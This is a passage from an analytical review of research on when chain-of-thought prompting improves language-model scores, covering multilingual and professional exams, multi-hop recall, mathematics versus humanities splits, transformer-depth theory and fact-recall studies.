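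The paper's explanation for the humanities losses is that models can't easily pick up Korean-specific context from other languages, so they write flawed explanations. The success of a Korean model is consistent with this. But the scores are too low to be strong evidence. HyperCLOVA X scored 14.4% in STEM without chain-of-thought prompting, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 19.7% in humanities with it, both below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Either the subset favours questions that models get wrong or the marking missed some answers.

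In *TurkishMMLU* (2024), GPT-4o gained 25.0 points in mathematics from five reasoned examples, the largest improvement in any subject, and scored 88.2% overall. Except for GPT-3.5, every model that scored below 60% with plain examples did worse with reasoned ones. When given plain examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote out solutions to all five, although the prompt already gave the answers, and often ran out of space before it reached the test question. This lowered its score without CoT and so exaggerates its gain from CoT.

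*IndicEval* (Bharti, Azad and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent of these tests. It uses English and Hindi questions from three Indian exams: UPSC for the civil service (politics and history), JEE for engineering colleges and NEET for medical schools. The table shows how many points the score changed when a CoT prompt replaced a prompt containing only the question.

| Exam | Gemini 2.0 Flash, English | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Hindi | Llama-3-70B, English | Llama-3-70B, Hindi |
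| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JEE physics | +8.3 | +24.8 | +7.4 | +6.4 |
| JEE chemistry | +8.8 | +6.1 | −2.6 | +6.1 |
| NEET physics | −4.8 | +4.9 | −7.1 | +19.5 |
| NEET chemistry | +24.0 | +40.0 | +7.0 | +2.1 |
| NEET biology | +12.9 | +5.4 | −3.2 | 0.0 |
| UPSC | +2.0 | +2.3 | +13.0 | +29.1 |

Gemini gained an average of 13.0 points in the sciences and 2.2 on the civil service exam, which is the usual split. The clearest counterexample in any of these studies is Llama, which gained 3.6 points in the sciences and 21.0 on the civil service exam.

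Part of the Hindi gain probably has nothing to do with reasoning. When Bharti and colleagues added only two or three plain examples to the prompt, Llama's Hindi civil service score rose from 39.5% to 60.5%. CoT then raised it to 68.6%. So about 21 of the 29 points came without any written reasoning, perhaps because the examples showed the model what kind of answer to give. The English gain is harder to explain this way, because plain examples raised the score only from 67% to 69%, while CoT raised it to 80%.

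This study's results also call for some caution. The headline gain of 27 points for Gemini in Hindi chemistry comes from subtracting a NEET score from a JEE score. The true gains are 40.0 points on NEET and 6.1 on JEE. NEET physics has only 42 questions, so Gemini's loss there in English amounts to two answers. Some percentages don't match the stated number of questions. For example, 75.93% in English JEE physics is 82 out of 108, but the set is said to have 95 questions. The results by subject leave out mathematics, although the collection includes it.

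Most evidence from lower-resource languages comes from models trained to reason rather than prompted to. For example, *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compared Qwen2.5-32B with s1, a version of it trained on reasoning written in English. On STEM questions, s1 scored 76.1% in Bengali against 56.5% for the original, and 95.7% in Swahili against 82.6%. All four percentages are consistent with a set of 46 questions, which would make the gains nine correct answers in Bengali and six in Swahili.

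### Medicine, law and accountancy

Professional exams are hard to classify as tests of recall or reasoning because they include both. A question might test recall by asking for a drug's class or a tax filing deadline, or reasoning by asking for the dose a patient of a given weight needs or the tax due on a stated income. Many others describe a case and require the candidate to recall a rule and then work out whether it applies.

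The medical results are also unclear. *A comparison of chain-of-thought reasoning strategies across datasets and models* (Hebenstreit et al., 2024) tested nine CoT instructions on six models from early 2023. It measured agreement with the answer key on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On questions from US medical licensing exams, the models averaged 0.21 with direct prompting and between 0.19 and 0.25 with CoT, depending on the instruction. On medical entrance exams, they averaged 0.28 with direct prompting and between 0.25 and 0.37 with CoT.

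With only 33 questions in each set, most of that variation could be noise. The best result on the entrance exams, 0.37, came from an instruction placed after the question, and the result was 0.26 when the same instruction came before it.

Takayama and Frank's medical results are also inconclusive. With GPT-3.5, clinical knowledge scores rose by 32.8 points in English and fell by 12.0 in Japanese. The questions should be similar in both languages, so a 45-point gap suggests a fault in one of the runs. The English gain also contradicts their statement that elementary mathematics gained most in both languages. Virology was among the subjects that fell most in both. On India's medical entrance exam, biology scores rose for Gemini and stayed level or fell for Llama.

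*AraSTEM* (2025) found that dentistry, medicine and pharmacy were the hardest subjects for the leading models on Arabic exams, where the best average score was 56%. The models answered with a CoT prompt, and there are no direct-answer scores for comparison, so we can't tell whether the reasoning steps helped.

The evidence that chain-of-thought prompting lowers scores is clearer for law. The "humanities" category in TMMLU+ mostly tests legal and financial professions. Of its 1,995 questions, 863 are about law and 1,027 are about taxation, trust practice and money laundering. All three models scored lower in this category with chain-of-thought prompting, by 7.9 to 14.0 points. International law and jurisprudence were also among the subjects where scores fell most in Japanese. But neither Tam and colleagues nor Takayama and Frank separate questions that present a case from questions that ask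 what the law is, and written steps might well help with the first kind while hurting on the second.

A little evidence from accountancy suggests that calculation matters more than the profession. *From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro* (2025) compared models with trained reasoning to their counterparts without it on Korean professional licence exams. Reasoning raised many models' scores on the accountancy exam, in contrast to other licences, and the paper attributes this to the amount of calculation involved.

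### Questions that chain several facts

Some questions, which researchers call *multi-hop*, contain no calculation but require recalling several facts in order, because each is needed to look up the next. An example is "A Russian scientist won the Nobel Prize in Physics in the year that Putin first became president. In which year did that scientist die?" One must first recall the year of the election (2000), then the Russian among that year's physics laureates (Alferov), then the year he died (2019).

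*Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning with a Multi-hop Reasoning Perspective* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces 480 questions of this kind with three hops and 166 with six. Language models drafted the questions and human annotators checked them. The answers are free text, so there are no options to eliminate or letters to extract, and three language models vote on whether each answer is correct.

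To compare prompts, they ran four models on 300 of the questions: DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao-1.5-pro, which are Chinese, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o.

| Prompt | Chinese models, direct | Chinese models, CoT | US models, direct | US models, CoT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In Chinese, no example | 62.5% | 65.5% | 57.5% | 60.5% |
| In Chinese, with an example | 62.0% | 65.5% | 59.5% | 61.0% |
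| In English, no example | 64.5% | 61.0% | 60.0% | 61.5% |
| In English, with an example | 61.5% | 63.5% | 56.0% | 60.5% |

CoT raised the score in seven of the eight comparisons, by 1.9 points on average across all eight. You et al. call this more substantial than the effect of the prompt's language or of an example. That's fair, but a 3-point difference on 300 questions is nine answers per model, so any single comparison could easily be noise.

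The effect may be modest partly because of how these models behave when they aren't asked for steps. It was much larger in Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which are trained to reason and let users turn that reasoning on or off. Across four of them, turning reasoning on raised scores by an average of 3.3 points on single-fact questions, 13.0 on three-hop questions and 16.9 on six-hop questions.

You and colleagues then split the multi-hop questions into their parts and asked each part separately, supplying the correct answer to the previous part. Reasoning now added only 3.3 points on the three-hop set and 5.6 on the six-hop set, so most of the benefit had come from linking the facts together. The questions cover culture, history and public figures as well as science, which suggests that the dependence between steps matters more than the subject.

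An earlier Chinese benchmark suggests that no single prompt suits every model. In *Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning of LLMs*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried five prompting strategies on 19 models, including direct answering and reasoning in Chinese or English. How well each strategy worked depended on the model's main language and on whether the question was about China or the world at large. They also wrote memory questions to test the facts that some of the reasoning questions relied on. Some models did badly because they didn't know the facts, while others remembered about equally well but differed in how well they reasoned.

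### How far the results agree

The table gives the average change in points for the benchmarks that report both categories. Science minus humanities is the size of the split.

| Benchmark | Models | Science | Humanities | Science minus humanities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TMMLU+ (Tam and colleagues) | 3 | −6.0 | −11.2 | +5.2 |
| E-EVAL (Hou and colleagues) | 14 | −2.2 | −4.8 | +2.5 |
| *KMMLU*, hard subset | 4 | +2.9 | −2.6 | +5.5 |
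| IndicEval (Bharti and colleagues) | Gemini 2.0 Flash | +13.0 | +2.2 | +10.9 |
| IndicEval (Bharti and colleagues) | Llama-3-70B | +3.6 | +21.0 | −17.5 |

The science column ranges from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 13, but the last column varies less. Without the two Indian results, it ranges from 2.5 to 5.5 points, close to the 5.9 in Hong Kong. One reason may be that a marking fault which loses some CoT answers in every subject lowers both categories, so its effect largely cancels out in the difference between them. That difference is therefore more trustworthy than either average. The cancellation isn't perfect, since long mathematical solutions are more likely to hit a limit on output length. This would lower science scores more than humanities scores and make the measured split too small.

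The comparison still has some weaknesses. All of these exams are multiple choice, so models can reach some answers by elimination. The 23 pairings aren't independent, because GPT-3.5, or ChatGPT running on it, appears in three of the four benchmarks. The models are also old. Even the 2026 Indian study reports its subject scores for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3, so the table provides little evidence about whether the split persists in current models.

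## Why do the gains concentrate in mathematics and science?

School subjects are a poor guide to what a question requires, so some studies sort questions by the work involved instead. These studies show a sharper split than the exam results. Written steps help a lot with calculation and formal logic, and very little with most other tasks. This is probably because later steps of a calculation depend on earlier results, which a model can't write down if it answers directly.

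### Results from 110 papers and 20 datasets

The broadest evidence comes from *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024), which combines a survey of published results with new tests. The team started with all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences on machine learning and language processing. Of these, 516 mentioned chain of thought at least twice, and 110 compared it with direct answering on the same model and dataset. Those papers contained 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. When a paper had tried several chain-of-thought prompts or several direct-answer prompts, the team used the best-performing prompt of each kind.

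"To CoT or Not to CoT?" sorted its comparisons of scores with and without chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting into 14 categories based on the task descriptions, without regard to the scores. CoT raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic and algorithmic tasks (such as sorting words or finding a shortest path), 12.3 on mathematics, which included physics questions, and 6.9 on logic. In the other 11 categories together, scores averaged 56.8% with CoT and 56.1% without.

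Sprague and colleagues call a problem *symbolic* if it fits naturally into a formal system that people agree on. Multiplying 12 by 4 is symbolic, but a question about where on a river you could hold a cup upright and catch water on a sunny day is not. MuSR, a set of long stories that includes murder mysteries, falls in between. The mysteries use a formal rule that the murderer must have had a motive, the means and an opportunity, but deciding who had a motive takes an ordinary understanding of people.

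"To CoT or not to CoT?" reports its own tests of 14 models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 20 datasets. The table gives the averages for direct answering and zero-shot CoT.

| Kind of dataset | Examples | Direct | Zero-shot CoT | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematical | GSM8K, MATH | 22.6% | 50.2% | +27.6 |
| Symbolic | BIG-Bench Hard, FOLIO | 45.2% | 56.1% | +10.9 |
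| Knowledge | MMLU, MMLU-Pro, ARC | 73.3% | 77.5% | +4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | MuSR, law-school admission tests | 58.3% | 60.3% | +2.0 |
| Commonsense | CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA | 74.8% | 75.7% | +0.9 |

Adding solved examples to both prompts changed the size of some gains but hardly changed which datasets benefited.

The gain in mathematics is probably underestimated because that category includes GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. All 14 models scored between 18% and 28% on GPQA under both prompts, about what guessing would give. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored above 70% on MMLU-Pro, so I suspect a fault in the GPQA runs. Scores on the other three mathematical datasets rose by an average of 36.8 points.

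Some of the "knowledge" gain is a marking artefact. On the harder half of ARC, a set of school science questions, the two largest gains were 10.7 points for GPT-4o-mini and 8.6 for Qwen2-7B. The marking program found no answer in 10.0% of GPT-4o-mini's direct outputs and 10.7% of Qwen2-7B's, but in less than 1% of each model's CoT outputs. Most of the remaining gain in this category came from MMLU-Pro, where scores rose by 10.3 points, compared with 3.2 on MMLU.

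### MMLU, MMLU-Pro and the equals sign

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They removed the 42% of MMLU questions that at least five of eight small models could answer, added 5,222 new ones and raised the number of options from four to as many as ten. They then compared CoT with direct answering on both benchmarks.

| Model | CoT gain on MMLU | CoT gain on MMLU-Pro |
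| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | +1.5 | +19.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −0.2 | +15.3 |
| Phi-3-medium | +1.4 | +8.2 |
| Gemma-7B | −3.6 | +6.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | −3.9 | +3.9 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that MMLU-Pro requires deliberate reasoning and MMLU mostly doesn't. That is plausible, but they changed the questions, their difficulty and the number of options all at once. They also changed the subject mix, raising the share of mathematics, physics, chemistry and engineering questions from 15% in MMLU to 39% in MMLU-Pro. In MMLU-Pro, 93% of the engineering questions come from a website of science and technology problems, while law, history, philosophy and health received no new questions.

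The scores by subject all come from chain-of-thought prompts. GPT-4o scored 76.1% in mathematics, 74.7% in physics, 70.1% in history and 51.0% in law. These scores show how hard each subject was for the model, but they can't be used to measure how much the reasoning steps helped, because there are no scores by subject without those steps to compare them with.

Sprague and colleagues split the questions in both benchmarks by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's chain of thought. They had identified the equals sign using a classifier trained on the words in questions and chains to predict when CoT would turn a wrong answer into a right one. That one character predicted this at least as well as the full set of words.

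Their headline figure, that as much as 95% of the MMLU gain came from questions with an equals sign, is close to the top of a wide range. The share ran from 10% for Llama 2 7B to 100% for Qwen2-7B, with a median of about 62%. It was 94% for Llama 3.1 70B, but that model's total gain was only 1.9 points. On MMLU-Pro, the share ran from 51% to 98%, with a median of about 89%.

A share of a small total is an unstable number. Dividing each group's contribution by its share of the questions gives a more useful one, the average gain within the group:

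| Benchmark | Questions with an equals sign | Average gain on those | Average gain on the rest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 10% | about 21 points | about 2 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 42% | about 25 points | about 2 points |

The gains within each group are nearly the same on MMLU and MMLU-Pro. So most of the difference in overall gain between the two benchmarks in these tests comes from how many questions lead to an equation, and little comes from MMLU-Pro's extra answer options or any general increase in difficulty.

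### Does sorting by the model's own output create the split?

One objection to this test is that the equals sign can appear in the chain of thought, so the sorting depends partly on how the model responded. Suppose a model answers 100 questions of the same kind and scores 50% directly and 60% with CoT. It happens to write an equation in half of its chains, and it gets 80% of those right, against 40% of the others. If direct accuracy is 50% in both halves, the test will show a gain of 30 points with equations and a loss of 10 points without them, even though the questions are all of the same kind.

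A model that interprets a physics problem correctly may well be more likely to write an equation, while one that misinterprets it may write vague prose, which would put a failed calculation in the group without equations. The test therefore can't establish the exact share of the gain that comes from mathematics. Evaluators also can't use it to decide in advance which questions to use CoT on, because the model has to generate the chain first.

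I don't think the objection weakens the broader finding much, though. The proportion of questions with an equals sign varies little between models (8% to 11% on MMLU and 35% to 44% on MMLU-Pro), so it seems to depend mainly on the questions. It also roughly matches the proportion of questions in subjects that involve calculation.

More importantly, the result is the same for groupings that could not have been based on the output, such as subject labels and the dataset categories in the first table. With CoT, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 46.8% to 88.4% in MMLU's elementary mathematics and from 39.6% to 71.5% in high-school mathematics. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 70B gained 23.8 points in mathematics, 23.8 in business and 23.5 in chemistry. The business questions include calculations, such as finding the annual interest rate on a used car that a buyer pays off in instalments over two years.

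Sprague and colleagues chose these subjects by the fraction of the direct-answering error that CoT removed. Medical genetics ranked second by this measure among the 70B model's MMLU subjects, based on a rise from 93 to 97 correct answers out of 100.

### Planning a solution and carrying it out

Solving a word problem involves working out what to calculate and then calculating it. A chain of thought could help with either, so Sprague and colleagues designed an experiment to separate them. In one of their problems, Courtney counted 48 people, but Kelly thinks this overstates the number by 20%. A plan for finding the true number is to divide 48 by 1.2. Carrying out the plan gives 40.

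They tested five ways of answering, all with solved examples in the prompt:

1. In direct answering, the model gives only the number.
2. In "plan plus direct solution", the model writes the plan as a short Python program and then gives the answer immediately.
3. In "plan plus CoT", it writes the same kind of program and then works through it step by step.
4. In ordinary CoT, it reasons in prose with no separate plan.
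5. In "plan plus external solver", it writes the program and a Python interpreter runs it.

For logic problems, the plan is a set of formal statements and the external solver is an automated theorem prover. If writing a good plan were the main benefit, the second method should do nearly as well as the third. The table averages the published results for Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o-mini.

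| Dataset | Direct | Plan, direct solution | Plan, CoT | Ordinary CoT | Plan, external solver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 26.1% | 27.9% | 77.6% | 83.2% | 81.3% |
| GSM8K-Hard (same problems, larger numbers) | 8.1% | 10.4% | 38.1% | 38.2% | 60.1% |
| ContextHub, deductive logic | 44.1% | 52.8% | 60.8% | 61.5% | 83.9% |
| ContextHub, abductive logic | 44.0% | 51.3% | 55.2% | 50.8% | 69.7% |
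| FOLIO, first-order logic | 62.3% | 60.8% | 63.4% | 63.3% | 58.9% |

On GSM8K, writing the plan raised accuracy by less than two points, and working through it added another 50. The models could usually write a correct program, since running their programs in an interpreter gave the right answer 81.3% of the time, but they couldn't predict the output without working through the program. This is good evidence that CoT helps with arithmetic mainly by letting the model carry out steps and keep track of the results.

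Results on GSM8K-Hard also support this. Its larger numbers make every step harder to carry out but leave the plan unchanged. Scores fell by 45 points with ordinary CoT and by only 21 with the external solver, which ended up 22 points ahead. Sprague and colleagues describe CoT as "a poor (but universal) approximation" to such solvers. On ordinary GSM8K, where the arithmetic is easy, three of the four models did slightly better with CoT than with the solver.

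The results for logic are much less clear. On the deductive problems, the plan alone produced about half of the improvement, and on the abductive ones it did as well as ordinary CoT. On FOLIO, none of the methods made much difference, and the external solver did worst, partly because 17% to 47% of the formal statements failed to run, depending on the model. The conclusion about carrying out steps is therefore well supported for arithmetic but only weakly supported for logic. Planning may also matter more in harder mathematics, because the plans in GSM8K are simple enough that a model may not need to write them down.

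### A calculation beside a single fact

Two physics questions from MMLU-Pro show why a model that answers directly has difficulty carrying out steps. In the first, a thin lens with a refractive index of 1.53 has a focal length of 10 inches in air, and the model must find its focal length in water, which has an index of 1.33. The formula is 1/*f* = (*n* − 1)*X*, where *f* is the focal length, *n* is the lens's index divided by that of its surroundings, and *X* depends only on the shape of the lens.

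1. In air, *n* − 1 = 1.53 − 1 = 0.53.
2. So *X* = 1 / (10 × 0.53) = 1/5.3.
3. In water, *n* = 1.53 / 1.33 = 1.1504.
4. So *n* − 1 = 0.1504.
5. The focal length in water is 5.3 / 0.1504 = 35.2 inches.

Steps 1 and 2 don't depend on steps 3 and 4, so a person with a helper could do both pairs at the same time. Nobody can start step 5 until both pairs are finished.

The second question is what happens to light to produce the colours in a soap bubble, and the answer is interference. The benchmark's worked solution correctly adds that light bounces between the two surfaces of the film, but a student who remembers the word "interference" can answer without keeping track of any intermediate result.

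Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers, each working on the output of the one below. A model can do many operations in parallel within a layer, but the number it can do in sequence in a single pass depends on the number of layers. Some calculations are short enough to finish in one pass. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 62.2% of the GSM8K problems correctly without CoT, and in the early Google experiments, CoT made no difference to PaLM on problems with one operation. But a long enough series of dependent operations won't fit in one pass, however wide the layers are.

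Each token a model writes becomes part of its input, which gets around this limit. Once "0.1504" is in the text, the model can use all its layers again for the next operation. The soap bubble question gives the extra passes no obvious calculation to work on, though whether they can help the model recall a half-remembered fact is a separate question.

Writing out steps doesn't guarantee that a model will use the right formula. GPT-4o got the lens question wrong with CoT because it used the difference 1.53 − 1.33 where it needed the ratio. It correctly worked that through to 26.5 inches, which wasn't among the options, and chose 25.2. When Wang and colleagues had experts review 120 of GPT-4o's errors on MMLU-Pro, the experts attributed 39% to faulty reasoning, 35% to missing specialist knowledge and only 12% to calculation.

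### What the theorems prove and what they assume

Theorists have formalized the argument about layers. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) study which problems a transformer with ideal weights could solve, depending on how many tokens it may write before answering. They express that number as a function of the input length, *n*.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can do |
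| --- | --- |
| None | Only problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve |
| In proportion to log *n* | At most slightly more; the paper identifies no concrete problem where this helps |
| In proportion to *n* | Simulate any finite-state machine, a device that updates one of a fixed number of states with each symbol it reads |
| In proportion to a power of *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

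A finite-state machine can keep track of five cups while someone swaps them around. Its state is the current order of the cups, and each swap changes it. A transformer that writes down the new order after each swap can follow the cups through any number of swaps. If the usual conjectures in complexity theory are right, a transformer that has to give the final order immediately can do so only up to some number of swaps.

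The limits on transformers without written steps rest on conjectures that certain classes of problems really are different. Merrill and Sabharwal also assume that the precision of the numbers inside the model grows only slowly with the length of the text. Their positive results use an idealised form of attention (the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens) and a slight change to the standard design. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises a similar result from 2024, in which CoT lets a transformer of constant depth solve inherently serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally many layers.

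These theorems show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. They also describe what happens as inputs grow without bound, so they don't establish whether a five-step lens problem on an exam exceeds what a particular model can do in one pass.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, address the first of these limits by starting from an already trained model, whatever the training method. They define a task's *ceiling* as the best accuracy that any fixed-depth circuit of a given size can reach on it. They prove that if you replace the model's chain with filler tokens or a restatement of the question, accuracy can't exceed the ceiling. They also prove that a fixed-depth circuit can read the answer from the completed chain at least as accurately as the model does, so all of the serial work is in writing the chain.

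They checked this on a generalised version of the cup problem. Small transformers trained to write steps solved it at every length tested, but their accuracy fell to chance when the steps were deleted. They then deleted the chains of open reasoning models (models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering) on two sets of competition mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME. Accuracy dropped by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of the chain did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling its individual tokens reduced it as much as deletion did.

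Nobody knows the ceiling for competition mathematics, so those drops are consistent with the theorem but don't test it. They may also overstate how much the chain of thought helps, because a model that has learned to rely on one could do worse without it than a model trained to answer directly.

*What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) reports that, on MMLU-Pro, a "probe" model gets most of the benefit of a chain from reading short local pieces of it. In one of eight configurations, the score was 49.8% with no chain, 75.9% with pieces of size three and 79.7% with the whole chain. This is not evidence against the serial account, which is about writing a chain, because the pieces came from a chain that was already complete. Any calculation had already happened, so a short piece could contain a result, such as "35.2 inches", that the probe model could use without the rest.

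### Gains outside mathematics

Sprague and colleagues found several gains that don't look mathematical. They tested 182 model-dataset pairs from their commonsense, knowledge and soft-reasoning datasets, using a strict significance threshold to account for the number of tests. CoT significantly improved results in 59 pairs. MMLU and MMLU-Pro account for 26 of those, and most of the clearest remaining cases are in StrategyQA and MuSR.

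Chain-of-thought prompting significantly improved the results of 10 of the 14 models on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining facts. The average gain was 4.3 points. Some gain was expected, because the dataset's designers built it to reward breaking a question into parts. Sprague and colleagues suggest that the gain is small because each part is easy. A little of the gain also came from marking. Gemma 2 9B gained 7.3 points, but the marking program had found no answer in 11.7% of its direct outputs.

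On the MuSR benchmark, chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4o's score from 70.8% to 87.6% on murder mysteries and from 45.3% to 67.6% on stories about where people would look for an object. Both require keeping track of several conditions at once. On a third part, about assigning people to tasks, scores fell by an average of 2.6 points when models were only instructed to reason. When they were also given one solved example of this task, Llama 3.1 70B scored 63.6% without reasoning and 89.2% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Flash went from 54.4% to 90.0%. Sprague and colleagues think the final step is hard to describe in an instruction and clearer in an example.

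The survey includes two more exceptions. Each question in MMLU's moral scenarios requires judging two situations separately and then choosing the option that matches both judgements, so the judgements are intermediate results. Performance also improved on a dataset of legal arguments about civil procedure, which involves applying rules to cases.

These explanations are reasonable but rather convenient, because if every dataset where CoT improves scores is then found to have a symbolic part, the claim that CoT helps with symbolic reasoning becomes hard to refute. The claim would be more convincing if CoT also reliably improved scores on symbolic datasets, but it doesn't.

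A formal structure isn't enough for CoT to help if the model makes too many mistakes in the steps to reach the right answer. The clearest case is the analytical section of the American law-school admission test. One puzzle asks for a valid timetable of six student reports over three days, given rules such as that George can only speak on Tuesday. This is about as formal as a problem in ordinary language can be, although Sprague and colleagues list the test under soft reasoning. The 14 models averaged 25.9% when answering directly and 28.0% with CoT, while guessing gives 20%. MuSiQue, which requires chaining facts together, also showed no overall improvement.

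### Would equal computation close the gap?

CoT also uses far more computation than direct answering. On MMLU, the answer began after about 19 characters with the direct prompt and after 277 to 834 with CoT, depending on the model. Sprague and colleagues argue that a fair comparison would give both methods the same amount of computation, for instance by combining direct answers from several different prompts. They therefore do not count the rise from 56.1% to 56.8% outside mathematics, symbolic tasks and logic as a success for CoT.

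They didn't run that comparison, but its likely result follows from the serial argument. Asking the lens question directly 20 times gives 20 parallel passes, each through the same number of layers. Combining the answers would cancel out some random errors but wouldn't let any pass use another's result. He and colleagues prove a version of this, showing that a transformer run any fixed number of times still falls short of the best possible performance on the task. So giving direct answering equal computation could easily eliminate a gain of less than a point on commonsense questions, but probably wouldn't come close to eliminating a 50-point gain on GSM8K.

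### Physics and descriptive biology

If the gains come from dependent steps, the gain in a science subject should follow the proportion of its questions that need them. Suppose that 70% of the questions on a physics exam and 10% of those on a biology exam lead to an equation, and that CoT adds 25 points on those questions and 2 on the rest, figures roughly based on the MMLU-Pro averages. The expected gain is then about 18 points in physics (0.7 × 25 + 0.3 × 2) and about 4 in biology, although both exams would count as STEM.

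The proportions in this example are invented, and neither subject has only one kind of question. Of the five solved physics examples in the MMLU-Pro prompt, three are calculations, and the other two ask about soap bubbles and the origin of short-period comets. Biology also includes calculations, such as the probability that two carriers of a recessive gene will have an affected child. The serial argument gives no reason to expect a gain on questions that ask for the name of a tissue or a treaty.

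## Can writing out steps help a model recall a fact?

Writing out steps can help a model recall a fact if the model has been trained to reason, and sometimes even if it hasn't. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that models often get a simple factual question wrong when they answer directly but right when they write some text first, even though the question requires no calculation. This makes the flat or falling humanities scores harder to explain.

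### The view that a model has a fact or lacks it

The usual view is that a model either has a fact in its weights or doesn't. Cao and colleagues relied on this view when they blamed missing local knowledge for poor results on Hong Kong subjects. *Measuring AI Reasoning* similarly describes many questions in TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two sets of short factual questions, as answerable by recalling a stored fact instead of constructing a solution. If this view is right, a wrong direct answer means the fact is missing, and writing out steps can't supply it.

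Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) prove in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* that reasoning can't supply obscure facts missing from a model's weights. They model these facts as random draws, where each candidate answer is equally likely to be correct and the answers to other questions give no clue. Everything a model writes without outside help comes from its weights and the question, so its final answer can't contain more information about the truth than the weights do. If the weights contain none and there are 1,000 possible answers, the error rate is at least about 90%, however long the model reasons.

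Under the theorem, a model's weights can still contain facts that the model fails to give in a direct answer. People often can't produce a name they know until they have thought about related things for a while. To find out whether something similar happens in language models, researchers needed a way to test whether a model has stored a fact without relying on its answer to a plain question about it.

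### Stored facts that models fail to produce

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) built such a test from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia. They count a fact as *encoded* if the model can reproduce it when given the text that leads up to it. One fact is that Bobby Paterson was the founding bassist of the Scottish band Love and Money. In one version of the test, the model gets the opening of the band's article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and has to continue it. In the other, it gets the same passage followed by a question asking for the bassist's name.

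The model answers each version eight times, and a grading model marks the answers. The fact counts as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers to either version are correct. Reasoning is off for this test because the model might otherwise work the answer out from other facts.

A fact counts as *known* only if the model passes a harder test without the passage. Two differently worded questions ask who the bassist was, and two reverse questions ask which band Paterson formed with the three musicians. The model must answer each of the four correctly in more than half of its attempts. Calderon and colleagues asked these questions with and without written steps.

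The table shows seven of the 13 models. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, takes the encoded facts that a model couldn't recall directly and gives the share it could recall by writing out steps. Gemini-3-Pro, for example, recovered 14.9 of a possible 25.8 percentage points.

| Model | How it came to write steps | Encoded | Encoded and known directly | Encoded and known only with steps | Share recovered |
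| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-3-Pro | Trained | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | Trained | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | Trained | 92.1% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 50% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Trained | 91.1% | 45.0% | 19.2% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted | 95.6% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Prompted | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 21% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Prompted | 42.9% | 10.4% | 3.6% | 11% |

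Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall about a quarter and a third of them directly, respectively. With reasoning, the seven reasoning models in the study recalled between 42% and 64% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly.

The models recovered far fewer of the facts that they hadn't encoded. The paper gives the share recovered as 5–15% in one place and 5–20% in another. Its detailed figures work out at about 4% to 19%, so the wider range is the better summary. For the best models, these percentages are based on few facts. Gemini-3-Pro failed to encode only about 40 facts, and it recovered about six of them when it reasoned.

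Recall failed most often for rare facts. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Among encoded facts, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but 63.3% of the rare ones. Reasoning added 11.3 percentage points for popular facts and 20.1 for rare ones.

These failure rates are higher than an exam would show, because a fact counted as recalled only if the model answered four questions about it correctly, and an exam normally tests each fact once. GPT-5 directly answered both questions that followed the order of the source text for 82.9% of its encoded facts, and both reverse questions for 74%.

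The recovery rates in the last column also don't subtract the facts that a model knows when it answers directly but not when it writes steps. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that there are some. A fact that the model gets right about half the time can also cross the threshold by chance from one set of eight answers to the next. A recovery rate of 21% could therefore occur with a much smaller CoT gain, or with none.

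The consistency analysis suggests that greater variety in answers matters most for the prompted models. If writing out steps only makes a model's answers more varied, the model should answer more questions correctly at least once over several attempts, without becoming more consistently correct. Reasoning models improved on both measures. The 4B, 12B and 27B versions of Gemma 3 found at least one correct answer more often but became less consistent, so CoT prompting mostly seems to have made their answers more varied. GPT-4.1 improved modestly on both.

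Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly gives trained models better access to stored facts. The models might instead infer the answer from other facts. Inference would also work less well for unencoded facts, because a model that lacks one fact about a band probably lacks others. They consider inference less likely because each question concerns a single relation. They also caution that trained and prompted models differ in size, data and many other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of training to reason.

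### Measuring what a model can reach in several attempts

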